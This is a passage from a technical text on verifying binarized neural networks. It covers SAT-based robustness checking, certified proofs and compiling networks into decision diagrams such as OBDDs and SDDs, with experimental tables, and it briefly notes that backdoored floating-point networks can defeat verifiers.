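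A claim can also cover all inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one image. Cheng and colleagues searched for any image that a network would classify with high confidence as both a priority road sign and a stop sign. They ran similar queries on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, requiring two classes to reach a given share of the maximum score. With the shared counts described in the previous section, their solver took these times:

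| Score required of both classes | Answer | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | possible | 54 seconds |
| 30% | possible | 57 seconds |
| 60% | possible | 10 minutes 50 seconds |
| 90% | impossible | 1 minute |

On a traffic sign network with layers of 500 neurons, the solver had not answered the 60% query after 90 minutes, but it took only 31 minutes without shared counts, and 41 minutes with them, to prove 95% impossible. Cheng and colleagues suspect that queries are hardest near the score where the answer changes from possible to impossible.

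We may learn little about the hidden layers from the "impossible" result at 90%. Where two classes have opposite weights, each activation adds to the score of exactly one of them. If the weights differ in 50 of 100 positions, as unrelated binary weights do on average, the two scores add up to at most 150, so they cannot both reach 90, whatever the earlier layers compute.

The difficulty also depends on which inputs are allowed. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, consider a rectangle that covers part of an image. Finding a rectangle that changes the label is NP-complete if each covered pixel can take its own value, but takes polynomial time if all covered pixels share one value, even though that value can be any real number.

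Each first-layer neuron's sum has the form m·c + q, which crosses zero at most once as c varies. N such neurons therefore have at most N crossing points, and between two neighbouring points no neuron in the network changes its output. So it is enough to run the network at each crossing point and at one value in each gap, which takes at most 2N + 1 runs per position of the rectangle. A 5 × 5 square has 576 positions on an MNIST image, so a network with 200 first-layer neurons could be checked without a SAT solver in about 231,000 runs.

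### Splitting the network in two

Narodytska and colleagues found that their formulas could be too large for a solver to handle comfortably in one piece. They therefore cut the network after its first block. The generator is the formula for the allowed inputs and the first block. The verifier is the formula for the remaining blocks and the wrong label. The two halves have only the first block's outputs in common, a small share of all the variables. The search alternates between them:

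1. The solver finds an allowed input that satisfies the generator and notes the resulting outputs of the first block.
2. It fixes these outputs in the verifier and looks for a solution. If there is one, the input from step 1 is a counterexample.
3. If there is none, the solver extracts a core, meaning a subset of the fixed outputs that is already enough to rule out the wrong label.
4. It adds a clause to the generator that forbids this combination, and returns to step 1.

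Each round removes at least one combination of outputs, so the search must end. If the generator runs out of solutions, the network is robust at that image.

For the input 110 with at most one flip, the generator might first return 110 itself, with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. In the verifier, h1 = 1 alone forces y to be true, so the core is h1 = 1 and the new clause is not-h1. Every allowed input makes h1 true, so the generator has no solutions left and the proof is complete after one round. If the solver had forbidden the full combination (h1 = 1, h2 = 0), it would have needed a second round for the inputs 010 and 111, which make both neurons true. Small cores matter much more in the experiments, where the 200 first-layer neurons have 2^200 possible combinations.

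The 2018 experiments used three data sets: ordinary MNIST, MNIST-rot with rotated digits, and MNIST-back-image with patches of photographs behind the digits. The network had four internal blocks, the first with 200 neurons and the others with 100. It correctly classified 95.7% of the test images in MNIST, 71% in MNIST-rot and 70% in MNIST-back-image. For each data set, Narodytska and colleagues picked 200 correctly classified images, 20 per digit, and set a limit of 300 seconds per query. They first allowed changes only to the half of the pixels that most influenced the output, then to all pixels if they found no counterexample.

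The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. The table shows how many of the 200 queries each method settled with a counterexample or a proof. The integer program expresses the neurons as linear inequalities and uses the optimizer SCIP, while the other two methods use the SAT solver Glucose.

| Data set | Largest change ε | Integer program | SAT | Guided search |
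|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| MNIST | 3 | 148 | 187 | 181 |
| MNIST | 5 | 165 | 191 | 188 |
| MNIST-rot | 1 | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| MNIST-rot | 3 | 155 | 193 | 198 |
| MNIST-rot | 5 | 170 | 196 | 198 |
| MNIST-back-image | 1 | 143 | 191 | 191 |
| MNIST-back-image | 3 | 67 | 107 | 119 |
| MNIST-back-image | 5 | 70 | 104 | 116 |

Of the 1,800 queries, guided search settled 1,559, plain SAT 1,528 and the integer program 1,173. Guided search settled only slightly more queries than plain SAT overall, and fewer on ordinary MNIST. Its main benefit was speed, as it took about 14 seconds per settled query on MNIST-rot, compared with about 60 for plain SAT. The integer program averaged 9 to 11 seconds on MNIST-rot, but its averages leave out the many queries it failed to settle.

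These counts include queries the solver settled by finding a way to fool the network, so they are not robustness rates. Narodytska and colleagues give the number of proofs only for MNIST-back-image. There, guided search proved the network robust on 138 images for ε = 1, on 21 for ε = 3 and on 4 for ε = 5. At ε = 5 it therefore found counterexamples for 112 images and ran out of time on 84. Including counterexamples also helps explain why the counts on the other two data sets rise with ε. A larger ε makes proofs harder but counterexamples more common, and a solver can stop at the first one it finds.

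### Solvers with built-in neuron constraints

Splitting the formula does not make it smaller. Jia and Rinard's solver, MiniSatCS, avoids most of the clauses by keeping each neuron as a single constraint. It extends MiniSat, a compact and widely used SAT solver.

Like most modern solvers, MiniSat uses conflict-driven clause learning. It guesses the value of a variable and propagates the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it traces the inferences back to the guesses that caused it, adds a clause forbidding that combination of guesses, and backtracks. The original constraints don't have to be clauses, as long as the solver can use them to infer values from a partial assignment and can give a reason for each inference.

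MiniSatCS applies the counting rules described in the previous section in both directions. Target-inferring works forward, from the inputs to the output, and operand-inferring works backward, from the output to the remaining inputs. The solver updates its counters whenever a variable in the neuron changes, so it never has to rescan the whole list. On the one-flip query, a solver with these rules could proceed like this:

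1. The query makes y false. Neuron y needs only one true input, so h1 and h2 must both be false.
2. Neither rule gives anything more, so the solver guesses x1 = 1.
3. Now h1 has one true literal, and a second would make it true. Therefore x2 = 0 and x3 = 1.
4. The input constraint needs two true literals, but it has only one and none is undecided. This is a conflict.
5. The solver traces the conflict back to its guess and learns the clause not-x1.
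6. With x1 = 0, the input constraint forces x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. Then h1 has two true literals and must be true, which contradicts step 1. There is no guess left to undo, so the query is unsatisfiable.

The dead end in step 4 is the input 101, which does fool the network but is two flips away from 110.

The solver needs clauses to trace a conflict back, so it has to translate an inference from a neuron into a reason clause. In step 3, the reason for x2 = 0 is "h1 or not-x1 or not-x2", since h1 would be true if x1 and x2 both were. A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 has far too many possible reason clauses to list, but the solver writes down only those that its search needs.

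Jia and Rinard measured the effect of built-in neurons by comparing MiniSatCS with MiniSat using clause encodings, the general-purpose solver Z3, and RoundingSat, which works on pseudo-Boolean inequalities. The table gives mean solving times in seconds for 40 test images, with a limit of one hour per image. The small network has two convolutional layers and the large one has four.

| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | MiniSat | Z3 |
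|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, CIFAR10, ordinary training | 0.267 | 0.361 | 327 | 412 |
| Large, MNIST, ordinary training | 0.664 | 33.9 | 226 | 147 |
| Large, MNIST, trained to resist attacks | 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.242 | 0.530 |

MiniSatCS was fastest in every comparison. It was about 25 to 5,000 times faster than MiniSat with clauses, although the two programs share most of their code. The speedup may not come entirely from how MiniSatCS handles neuron constraints, because Jia and Rinard also changed how it chooses the values it guesses. RoundingSat, which also reasons about whole inequalities, came close to its speed in one case.

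Some networks remain intractable even with a faster solver. Both large networks in the table were trained to keep their neurons' thresholds low. When Jia and Rinard trained the same MNIST architecture without keeping the thresholds low, MiniSatCS hit the one-hour limit on 70% of the images.

On networks that suit it, however, the solver is fast enough to check a whole test set and find counterexamples that an ordinary attack misses. One small MNIST network classified 80.7% of test images correctly under a standard gradient-based attack with changes of up to 0.3. The exact search reduced this to 66.4%, because it found counterexamples that the attack had missed for about one image in seven.

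### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, without trusting the solver. An answer of "unsatisfiable" can't be checked this way. A bug that makes the solver skip part of the search could hide a counterexample, and the solver would then return "unsatisfiable", just as it does for a robust network. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual neural network verification competition have repeatedly given wrong answers.

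Proving the solver itself correct scales poorly to programs as complicated as modern SAT solvers. The usual alternative is for the solver to write a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer, which a much simpler program then checks. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) added such proofs to CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that also handles XOR constraints. Doing so exposed a bug in its XOR code that the solver's routine tests on random inputs could not have found.

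Proof checking is less mature for ordinary networks. The verifier Marabou can produce proofs, but according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends on the number of times Marabou splits a problem into cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced the size of these proofs by an order of magnitude on several benchmarks. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the checker too (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a first certified checker for neural network verification and says similar checkers should follow for other solvers.

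Proofs about BNNs need no floating-point arithmetic, because every step counts literals. However, the standard proof formats for SAT solvers have no step for "this clause follows from that neuron", so MiniSatCS cannot certify its answers. Yang and colleagues built the missing pieces around CryptoMiniSat:

1. The solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, accepts clauses, XOR constraints and neurons together. It records each inference from a neuron during the search, but writes the corresponding clause into the proof only if the analysis of a conflict uses it.
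2. A translator adds hints to the proof about which earlier steps each new clause depends on. It does not check the steps that involve neurons.
3. The checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, verifies every step. Its developers proved it correct down to the machine code with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler also has a proof of correctness.

Without the bookkeeping, a proof for the one-flip query takes nine steps:

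| Step | Clause | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not-h1 | neuron y and not-y |
| 2 | h1 or not-x1 or not-x2 | neuron h1 |
| 3 | h1 or not-x1 or x3 | neuron h1 |
| 4 | x2 or not-x3 | input constraint |
| 5 | not-x1 | steps 1–4 |
| 6 | x1 or x2 | input constraint |
| 7 | x1 or not-x3 | input constraint |
| 8 | h1 or not-x2 or x3 | neuron h1 |
| 9 | the empty clause | steps 1 and 5–8 |

The checker tests each step by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. For step 2, it assumes that h1 is false while x1 and x2 are true. Neuron h1 then has two true literals and must be true, so the clause holds. For step 5, it assumes that x1 is true. Steps 1 and 2 then give not-x2, and steps 1 and 3 give x3, which together violate step 4. The last clause contains no literals and can never be true, so deriving it shows that the original constraints contradict each other. The checker does not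 guess or search, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

CryptoMiniSat-BNN also differs from MiniSatCS in the clauses it records as reasons. Suppose h1 is false although x1, x2 and not-x3 are all true. MiniSatCS would record the clause "h1 or not-x1 or not-x2 or x3", which lists every true literal. CryptoMiniSat-BNN lists only as many as the threshold requires, for example "h1 or not-x1 or not-x2". This shorter clause rules out twice as many assignments.

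A solver that logs proofs can use only techniques that the proof format can express. Yang and colleagues therefore had to disable one simplification, which replaces a variable inside a neuron with an equivalent one, and restrict another. Their solver was still about twice as fast as MiniSatCS in a comparison without proof logging. On 960 robustness queries, its slowest run took 75 seconds, compared with 309 for MiniSatCS.

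Of those 960 queries, 125 are unsatisfiable and therefore need a proof. Yang and colleagues ran three combinations of solver and checker on them, with a 500-second limit. CaDiCaL is a leading solver for clauses.

| Form of the neurons | Solver and checker | Solved | Solved and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | CaDiCaL, cake_lpr | 77 | 77 |
| Pseudo-Boolean inequalities | RoundingSat, VeriPB | 123 | 67 |
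| Built-in constraints | CryptoMiniSat-BNN, cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 |

The two older routes fail at different stages. The clause route fails during solving, since the checker confirmed every proof that CaDiCaL produced. In the pseudo-Boolean route, RoundingSat solved nearly every query, but VeriPB ran out of time checking almost half of its proofs, even though Yang and colleagues used the ordinary version of VeriPB, not its formally verified checker. On the queries that both routes certified, the new pipeline was 9 times faster than the clause route and 18 times faster than the pseudo-Boolean one, counting both solving and checking.

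The checker also exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites "fewer than k of these literals are true" as "at least n − k + 1 of their negations are true", so that it can treat both cases alike. For h1, the result is "at least 2 of not-x1, not-x2, x3". The code negated the literals but did not update the record that linked them to the counters. If x1 then became true, for example, the solver could add it to the count of true literals, although not-x1 had just become false, and such wrong counts led to wrong inferences. Yang and colleagues found the error when they ran benchmark queries through the checker, and they write that conventional testing would have had difficulty finding it.

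### What a checked proof does not cover

According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, users of verified proof checkers must trust the formal definitions of the input format and of what the constraints mean, the model of the computer that runs the checker, and the theorem prover used to establish the checker's correctness. They do not need to trust the solver or the translator.

The proof starts from the file of constraints, not the trained network. If the encoding contains one of the mistakes described in the previous section, the checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong network. Comparing the formula's output with the deployed program's on many inputs would probably catch a frequent error but might miss a rare one.

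The deployed program can also behave differently from its mathematical description. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built floating-point networks with hidden backdoors that activate only on machines that add numbers in a particular order or with a particular precision. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, because each analyzed the ideal network rather than the program as it runs. This attack cannot exploit a BNN's integer sums, but it could still exploit floating-point preprocessing or run-time batch normalization.

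A robustness proof covers one image and one kind of change. Each of the 138 proofs for MNIST-back-image at ε = 1 applies only to its own image. None covers a digit that shifts sideways by one pixel, which can alter many pixels by far more than one grey level. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the solver found counterexamples for 835 of the 960 queries, so robustness could not be proved for those.

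## Compiling a network into a decision diagram

Knowledge compilation is an alternative to running a SAT solver for every query. It translates the network once into a form that is easy to query. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) lists the operations such a form should make efficient, including counting and listing a function's solutions and testing whether two functions are equivalent. Researchers have mainly compiled BNNs into OBDDs and sentential decision diagrams (SDDs).

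### Ordered binary decision diagrams

An OBDD is a graph with one starting node. Each inner node tests a variable and has one outgoing edge for the value 0 and another for the value 1. Every path ends at a leaf labelled 0 or 1, which is the function's value. All paths test the variables in the same order, each at most once, but a path can skip variables that make no difference.

In a reduced OBDD, no node has two edges to the same node, and no two nodes test the same variable and have the same successors. For a fixed variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced OBDD. Two networks are therefore equivalent if and only if their reduced diagrams are identical, and a function with no solutions reduces to the single leaf 0.

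The running example computes y = x2 OR (x1 XOR x3). If the diagram tests x2 first, then x1, then x3, it has four decision nodes:

| Node | Tests | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x2 | B | leaf 1 |
| B | x1 | C | D |
| C | x3 | leaf 0 | leaf 1 |
| D | x3 | leaf 1 | leaf 0 |

The input 101 leads from A to B to D and ends at leaf 0, as in the truth table.

The order x1, x2, x3 needs five nodes. The effect of x3 depends on x1, so the diagram needs two nodes for x2, one for each value of x1. Any order in which x1 and x3 are adjacent needs only four nodes.

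The gap in size between a good and a bad variable order can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, suppose a function checks whether two 20-bit strings are equal. If the diagram tests the first bit of both strings, then the second bit of both, and so on, it needs 60 nodes. If it tests the whole first string before the second, it must distinguish all 2^20 possible first strings and needs 3,145,725 nodes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* that finding the best order is NP-hard in general. Their compiler takes the pixels row by row, from left to right.

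### What makes a diagram easy to query

A node that tests x, with successor f for 1 and g for 0, stands for the formula "(x and f) or (not-x and g)". This formula has two useful properties:

- Decomposability: the two sides of each "and" have no variables in common. Here, f and g never mention x, because no path tests a variable twice.
- Determinism: the two sides of each "or" are never true together. Here, one side requires x and the other requires not-x.

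With decomposability, any solution of one side of an "and" can go with any solution of the other, so the numbers of solutions multiply. With determinism, the two sides of an "or" share no solutions, so the numbers add. In the table, C and D each have one solution, which gives B two. Node A has four solutions with x2 true and two with x2 false, six in total. A program can count this way in one pass from the leaves to the start. This does not work on a CNF formula, because its clauses share variables. OBDDs also speed up explanation. A program can compute the complete reason behind a decision in time proportional to the diagram's size, as *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes.

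An SDD keeps both properties but can branch on a group of variables at once. Its shape follows a variable tree, or vtree, a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. At each fork of the tree, the SDD splits the variables into a left and a right group and lists pairs, each made up of a condition on the left group and a function of the right group. For every setting of the left group, exactly one condition holds. With x1 and x3 on the left and x2 on the right, the running example becomes two pairs:

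- if x1 XOR x3, the value is true
- if x1 and x3 are equal, the value is x2

An OBDD corresponds to a vtree in which every fork splits off a single variable. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) calls such trees linear. SDDs can also use other trees, which can make them exponentially smaller than OBDDs, as Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) note in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*. However, the compiler then has to find a good tree, not just a good variable order.

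### One neuron is a grid

To check whether at least k of n literals are true, a decision diagram only needs to track how many have been true so far. Zhang and colleagues arrange the nodes in a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. Each path starts in the top left corner and moves down one row for a true literal or right one column for a false one. After k true literals, the path leaves the grid at the bottom and ends at leaf 1. After n − k + 1 false literals, the count can no longer reach k, so the path leaves on the right and ends at leaf 0.

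The grid has k(n − k + 1) decision nodes. For h1 ("at least 2 of x1, x2, not-x3"), that makes four:

| Row, column | Tests | Still needed | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | x1 | 2 | row 1, column 2 | row 2, column 1 |
| 2, 1 | x2 | 1 | row 2, column 2 | leaf 1 |
| 1, 2 | x2 | 2 | leaf 0 | row 2, column 2 |
| 2, 2 | x3 | 1 | leaf 1 | leaf 0 |

The edges in the last row are swapped because the literal is not-x3. The order of the inputs does not affect the size, since only the count matters.

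A neuron with 784 inputs and threshold 392 needs 392 × 393 = 154,056 nodes. This is the maximum for 784 inputs and about half the number of auxiliary variables in the sequential counter. The program builds the grid backward from the leaves and attaches each new node to two existing ones, so each node takes constant time. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds to build the diagram for a constraint that allows up to 200 flips among 784 inputs. An earlier algorithm, which also counts true literals but uses dynamic programming, took 1,123 seconds.

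Neurons with real weights can be much harder to compile. After i inputs, there are up to 2^i different partial sums. The other n − i inputs can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts. Two partial sums can be treated as the same case if the same amounts would lift them over the threshold, so there are at most 2^(n−i) + 1 cases to distinguish. The smaller of these two limits is largest about halfway through the inputs, which gives the bound proved by Shi and colleagues, of order 2^(n/2) nodes. For 784 inputs, this is about 10^118.

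If the weights are integers whose absolute values add up to W, there are at most W + 1 partial sums at each step, so the diagram has at most on the order of nW nodes. For weights of −1 and +1, W equals n, and the bound grows quadratically with n, like the grid. Weights with a few decimal places can be scaled up to integers. For example, Shi and colleagues' neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 becomes 115·A + 95·B − 105·C ≥ 52, with W = 315. The bound nW is 945, although the neuron computes the same function as h1 and needs only four nodes. Each further decimal place multiplies W by ten, so the method is practical for coarse weights but can become very slow for precise ones.

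### Why a whole network can explode

A diagram's width is the largest number of nodes that test the same variable. The diagram for the neuron with 784 inputs has width 392, because it never has to distinguish more than 392 counts. A diagram for two such neurons that read the same pixels must distinguish pairs of counts, and a single step can have up to 392², or about 154,000, pairs. For ten neurons, the limit is around 10^26 combinations.

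Combining two diagrams with "and" or "or" can produce as many nodes as the product of their sizes, but the result is often much smaller. In the running example, h1 and h2 have four nodes each, so the bound is 16, but "h1 or h2" has only five nodes under the variable order x1, x2, x3. The two neurons read the same inputs, so many pairs of counts never occur, and others lead to the same output.

Larger networks do not always compile into small diagrams. Zhang and colleagues compiled a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons. The diagram for a neuron with 36 inputs needs at most 342 nodes, so the diagrams for the 15 neurons in the first layer have at most 5,130 nodes in total. The ten diagrams for the whole network, one per digit, have 153 million nodes.

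### Combining diagrams from the inputs upward

Shi and colleagues compile the network bottom-up, first compiling each neuron into a diagram over its own inputs, then replacing every hidden variable with the diagram of the neuron that produces it. For example, a node in y's diagram that tests h1 and has successors f and g becomes "(h1 and f) or (not-h1 and g)", where h1 is a diagram over x1, x2 and x3. The compiler repeats this until only the network's inputs remain as variables.

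They compiled classifiers for handwritten digits, drawn in 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels, into SDDs. One SDD has 5,900 nodes and covers all 2^256 (about 10^77) possible images, not just those near a particular digit.

How hard a network is to compile thus depends on how many neurons' counts overlap, as well as on the number of pixels. The diagram for a binarized neuron that reads a 3 × 3 patch has at most 25 nodes, and after testing those nine pixels, the network's diagram only needs to keep the neuron's output bit. Even with real weights, 2^(9/2) is only about 23. If the patches barely overlap, a vtree can group the pixels by patch and keep the parts of the SDD small. In a fully connected layer, the diagram has to track every neuron's count until the last pixel.

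Bottom-up compilation can also run out of memory even when the final diagram is small, because the intermediate diagrams can be far larger.

### Learning the diagram with a SAT solver

Shih and colleagues avoid these intermediate diagrams by treating compilation as a learning problem. They adapt a method that Dana Angluin devised for learning finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings. The learner starts with a guess at the diagram and improves it with two kinds of query:

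1. A membership query asks for the network's output on one input. Running the network answers it.
2. An equivalence query asks whether the current diagram agrees with the network on every input in a chosen region. A SAT solver searches the region for an input on which they differ.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner uses it to refine the diagram and asks again. If no such input exists, the diagram is exact on that region.

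For a finished diagram with n nodes over m variables, the method needs n equivalence queries, each a call to the SAT solver, and 6n² + n·log m membership queries, each a run of the network. A diagram with 12,297 nodes could therefore take 12,297 solver calls and about 900 million network runs.

The test network had 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. It distinguished the digits 0 and 8 on 8 × 8 images with 94% accuracy. The regions contained all images within a given number of flipped pixels of a 0, an 8 or a drawing of a smiling face. Zhang and colleagues later ran their own compiler, BNNQuanalyst, on the same network and regions, with a limit of 8 hours:

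| Image | Flips | Learned diagram | Learning time | BNNQuanalyst diagram | BNNQuanalyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2,202 nodes | 2,210 s | 2,437 nodes | 0.01 s |
| 8 | 7 | 2,431 nodes | 3,231 s | 2,907 nodes | 0.03 s |
| Face | 4 | 6,048 nodes | 3,481 s | 5,875 nodes | 0.04 s |
| Face | 5 | 12,297 nodes | 25,645 s | 13,127 nodes | 0.09 s |
| Face | 6 | none | over 8 hours | 31,067 nodes | 0.25 s |

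The network's answer never changes within five flips of the 0, so the diagram is a single leaf, which the learner found in less than two seconds. The face was the hardest case, perhaps because it looks like neither digit.

The two diagrams differ in size partly because they represent different functions. The learned diagram matches the network inside the region and can take any value outside it. BNNQuanalyst's diagram is true only for inputs that lie inside the region and get a particular label.

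The learner took seven hours on this network, but a computer could have checked the region directly in seconds, because the network is tiny and only about 8.3 million images lie within five flips of the face.

### Building block by block inside a region

The learner needs only the network's outputs and a formula to pass to the solver, so it makes little use of the network's layers. Zhang and colleagues use them directly in BDD4BNN, the predecessor of BNNQuanalyst. Both tools build the diagram in these steps:

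1. Build the grid of the region's cardinality constraint. For at most r flipped pixels out of n, it has (n − r)(r + 1) nodes.
2. Build the grid of each neuron in the first block, link it to a new variable for the neuron's output, and combine all of these with the region. The resulting diagram relates each allowed input to the block's output bits.
3. Drop the input variables from a copy of this diagram. What remains is the set of feasible outputs, the bit patterns that at least one allowed input produces.
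4. Build the next block for these patterns only, join it to the previous ones, and remove the variables in between. Repeat this for every internal block.
5. For each class, add the comparisons from the output block. This gives one diagram per class, containing the allowed inputs that receive that label.

In the running example, the images within one flip of 110 are 110, 010, 100 and 111. The feasible outputs (h1, h2) are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so h1 = 0 does not occur. The output neuron is true for both patterns, so the diagram for y = 1 is the region itself, and the diagram for y = 0 is the leaf 0.

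Step 3 greatly reduces the number of patterns the second block must handle. In a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, that block would otherwise have to handle 2^50 patterns. A region of two flips contains only 5,051 images and so produces at most 5,051 patterns. Zhang and colleagues compiled this region in 0.42 seconds with one worker (a parallel process) when they used feasible outputs, but the compiler failed without them even with 39 workers. Combining the neurons of a layer in halves, instead of adding them one by one, also saves time because it leads to the same diagram through smaller intermediate ones. On a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, this cut the time for four flips from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds.

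Step 3 helps little if the region is the whole input space. The table gives BNNQuanalyst's results on networks that classify shrunken MNIST digits. Each node count is the total for the diagrams of all ten classes.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Nodes | Time, one core | Time, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 14.9% | 16,834 | 1.2 s | 0.26 s |
| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25.1% | 19,535 | 31 s | 0.96 s |
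| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 33.7% | 5,071,376 | 425 s | 13 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 153,448,311 | 10,947 s | 111 s |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | none | over 8 hours | over 8 hours |

The second network has more than twice as many hidden neurons as the first, but its diagram has hardly more nodes, because 16 pixels allow only 65,536 images. With 64 inputs, even ten hidden neurons were too many, because after half the pixels their counts can form up to 2^32 combinations, about 4 billion. None of the networks that BNNQuanalyst compiled completely is a useful classifier. The best recognizes a third of the digits, compared with a tenth for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues included these networks to measure the compiler's speed, not as realistic applications.

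Restricting the region makes it possible to compile much larger networks. The next table gives average times with 39 workers for ten MNIST images per network, with a limit of 8 hours and 256 gigabytes of memory. The averages exclude images on which BNNQuanalyst failed.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | 0.63 s | 0.69 s | 0.98 s |
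| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.4% | 5.9 s | 45 s | 1,086 s (2 failed) |
| 400 | 100 | 83.4% | 30 s | 401 s | 8,938 s (8 failed) |
| 784 | 100 | 85.1% | 102 s | 1,962 s (1 failed) | 5,702 s (8 failed) |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87.0% | 45 s | 38 s | 272 s |

This test used twelve networks, four of them trained on pictures of clothing. Across all twelve, BNNQuanalyst completed 119 of 120 regions at four flips and 95 of 120 at five. With a single core, it completed 108 at four flips and 69 at five.

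The last network has 200 hidden neurons, twice as many as the one above it, but was much easier to compile. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the number of neurons per layer matters more than the number of layers. This may be because the diagram of a block tests the inputs before the outputs. After the last input, it needs a separate node for every feasible output pattern, and a wider layer can give different patterns to more of the images.

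One comparison in the BDD4BNN experiments fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks with 784 inputs and four hidden layers that differed only in the first layer, which had 30 neurons in one and 50 in the other. At six flips, BDD4BNN took an average of 238 seconds on one core for the 30-neuron network, with no failures. For the 50-neuron network, it averaged 11,058 seconds and failed on one of the ten images. BDD4BNN ran out of memory for every image on two networks with only 100 inputs but 100 neurons in the first layer.

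The diagram's size also depends on how often the label changes within the region. For the image of a 0 and four flips, the 200-neuron network's diagram has 3,901 nodes, of which 780 × 5 = 3,900 form the region's own grid and one is a leaf. The network therefore gives all 15.7 billion images in the region the same label. A less robust network, with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, has a diagram of 1.1 million nodes at four flips, although the region contains only 4.1 million images.

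A diagram may not be worth building just to count failures in regions this small. The 100-input network has 15,500 weights, so running it on 4.1 million images takes about 63 billion elementary steps, or roughly a minute on one modern processor core. BNNQuanalyst took an average of 29 minutes on one core. A diagram may also not be worth building for this purpose in its experiments where up to 25 chosen pixels can vary freely, since 25 pixels allow only 34 million images. Diagrams have the advantage on larger regions. A region of up to five flips around a 784-pixel image contains 2.4 trillion images. Checking them one by one on the 200-neuron network would take around 10^17 elementary steps, whereas BNNQuanalyst finished in under five minutes on average.

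The tools can also reuse existing diagrams. To widen a region from r flips to r + 1, they compile only the images with exactly r + 1 flips and add them to those diagrams.

### Starting from clauses, and other target forms

A general-purpose compiler could in principle turn a network's CNF formula into an OBDD, with no special treatment of neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried this on twelve regions, using formulas produced by the encoder of Baluta and colleagues. Every attempt ran past 8 hours. The smallest formula had 337,646 variables and 601,556 clauses. BNNQuanalyst compiled the network and region that formula encodes in 0.33 seconds, into a diagram of 809 nodes. The general-purpose compiler is probably slower partly because the clauses break each neuron into hundreds or thousands of auxiliary variables, so the compiler can no longer use the simple count that keeps the grid small.

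The reverse translation, from diagram to CNF, was no better. For one network with 100 inputs and a region of four flips, it produced 69 million clauses, compared with about 600,000 from encoding the network directly.

Compilers can also target forms with fewer restrictions than OBDDs and SDDs. One such form, d-DNNF, keeps decomposability and determinism but does not require the whole circuit to follow a single vtree. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) notes that compilers for such forms handle larger formulas, but that the results are harder to combine with other circuits. For a BNN, these forms would suit a compiler that takes in the whole network at once and then counts, much more than layer-by-layer construction, which combines diagrams at every step.

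Tensor trains are a more recent candidate. A tensor train stores two small matrices for each variable, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To evaluate the function, a program picks the matrix that matches each variable's value and multiplies the chosen matrices in order. *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* (2025) proved that tensor trains are more succinct than OBDDs and support in polynomial time every operation that OBDDs do. Any OBDD converts into a tensor train, so an OBDD compiler can serve as a first step, but the paper leaves open whether there is a better way to build a tensor train. When a program multiplies tensor trains together exactly, the size of the result can grow exponentially with the number of trains.

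Some compilers produce approximate results to keep them small. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) describes one for certain probabilistic classifiers. The compiler rewrites the classifier as a comparison between a threshold and a polynomial, which generalizes a neuron's weighted sum, and then builds an approximate OBDD from this comparison. A method by Dierckx and colleagues lists solutions up to a fixed limit and builds two circuits from them, one for a lower bound and one for an upper bound. Such bounds can still answer a question with certainty, for example when the upper bound on the number of failures is acceptably low.

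## Counting how often a property fails

Suppose one network misclassifies just one of the 5,051 images within two pixel flips of a 100-pixel digit, and another network misclassifies all of them. A SAT solver gives the same answer for both, that a counterexample exists. Counterexamples nearly always exist, as they did for most of the queries that Yang and colleagues ran, so a yes-or-no answer rarely distinguishes one network from another, but the number of counterexamples can.

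In the running example, seven inputs lie within two flips of 110 (all except 001). Two of them, 000 and 101, change the decision, so the failure rate is 2/7, or about 29%. A larger region can have a lower rate. Allowing three flips adds only 001, which does not change the decision, so the rate drops to 2/8, or 25%.

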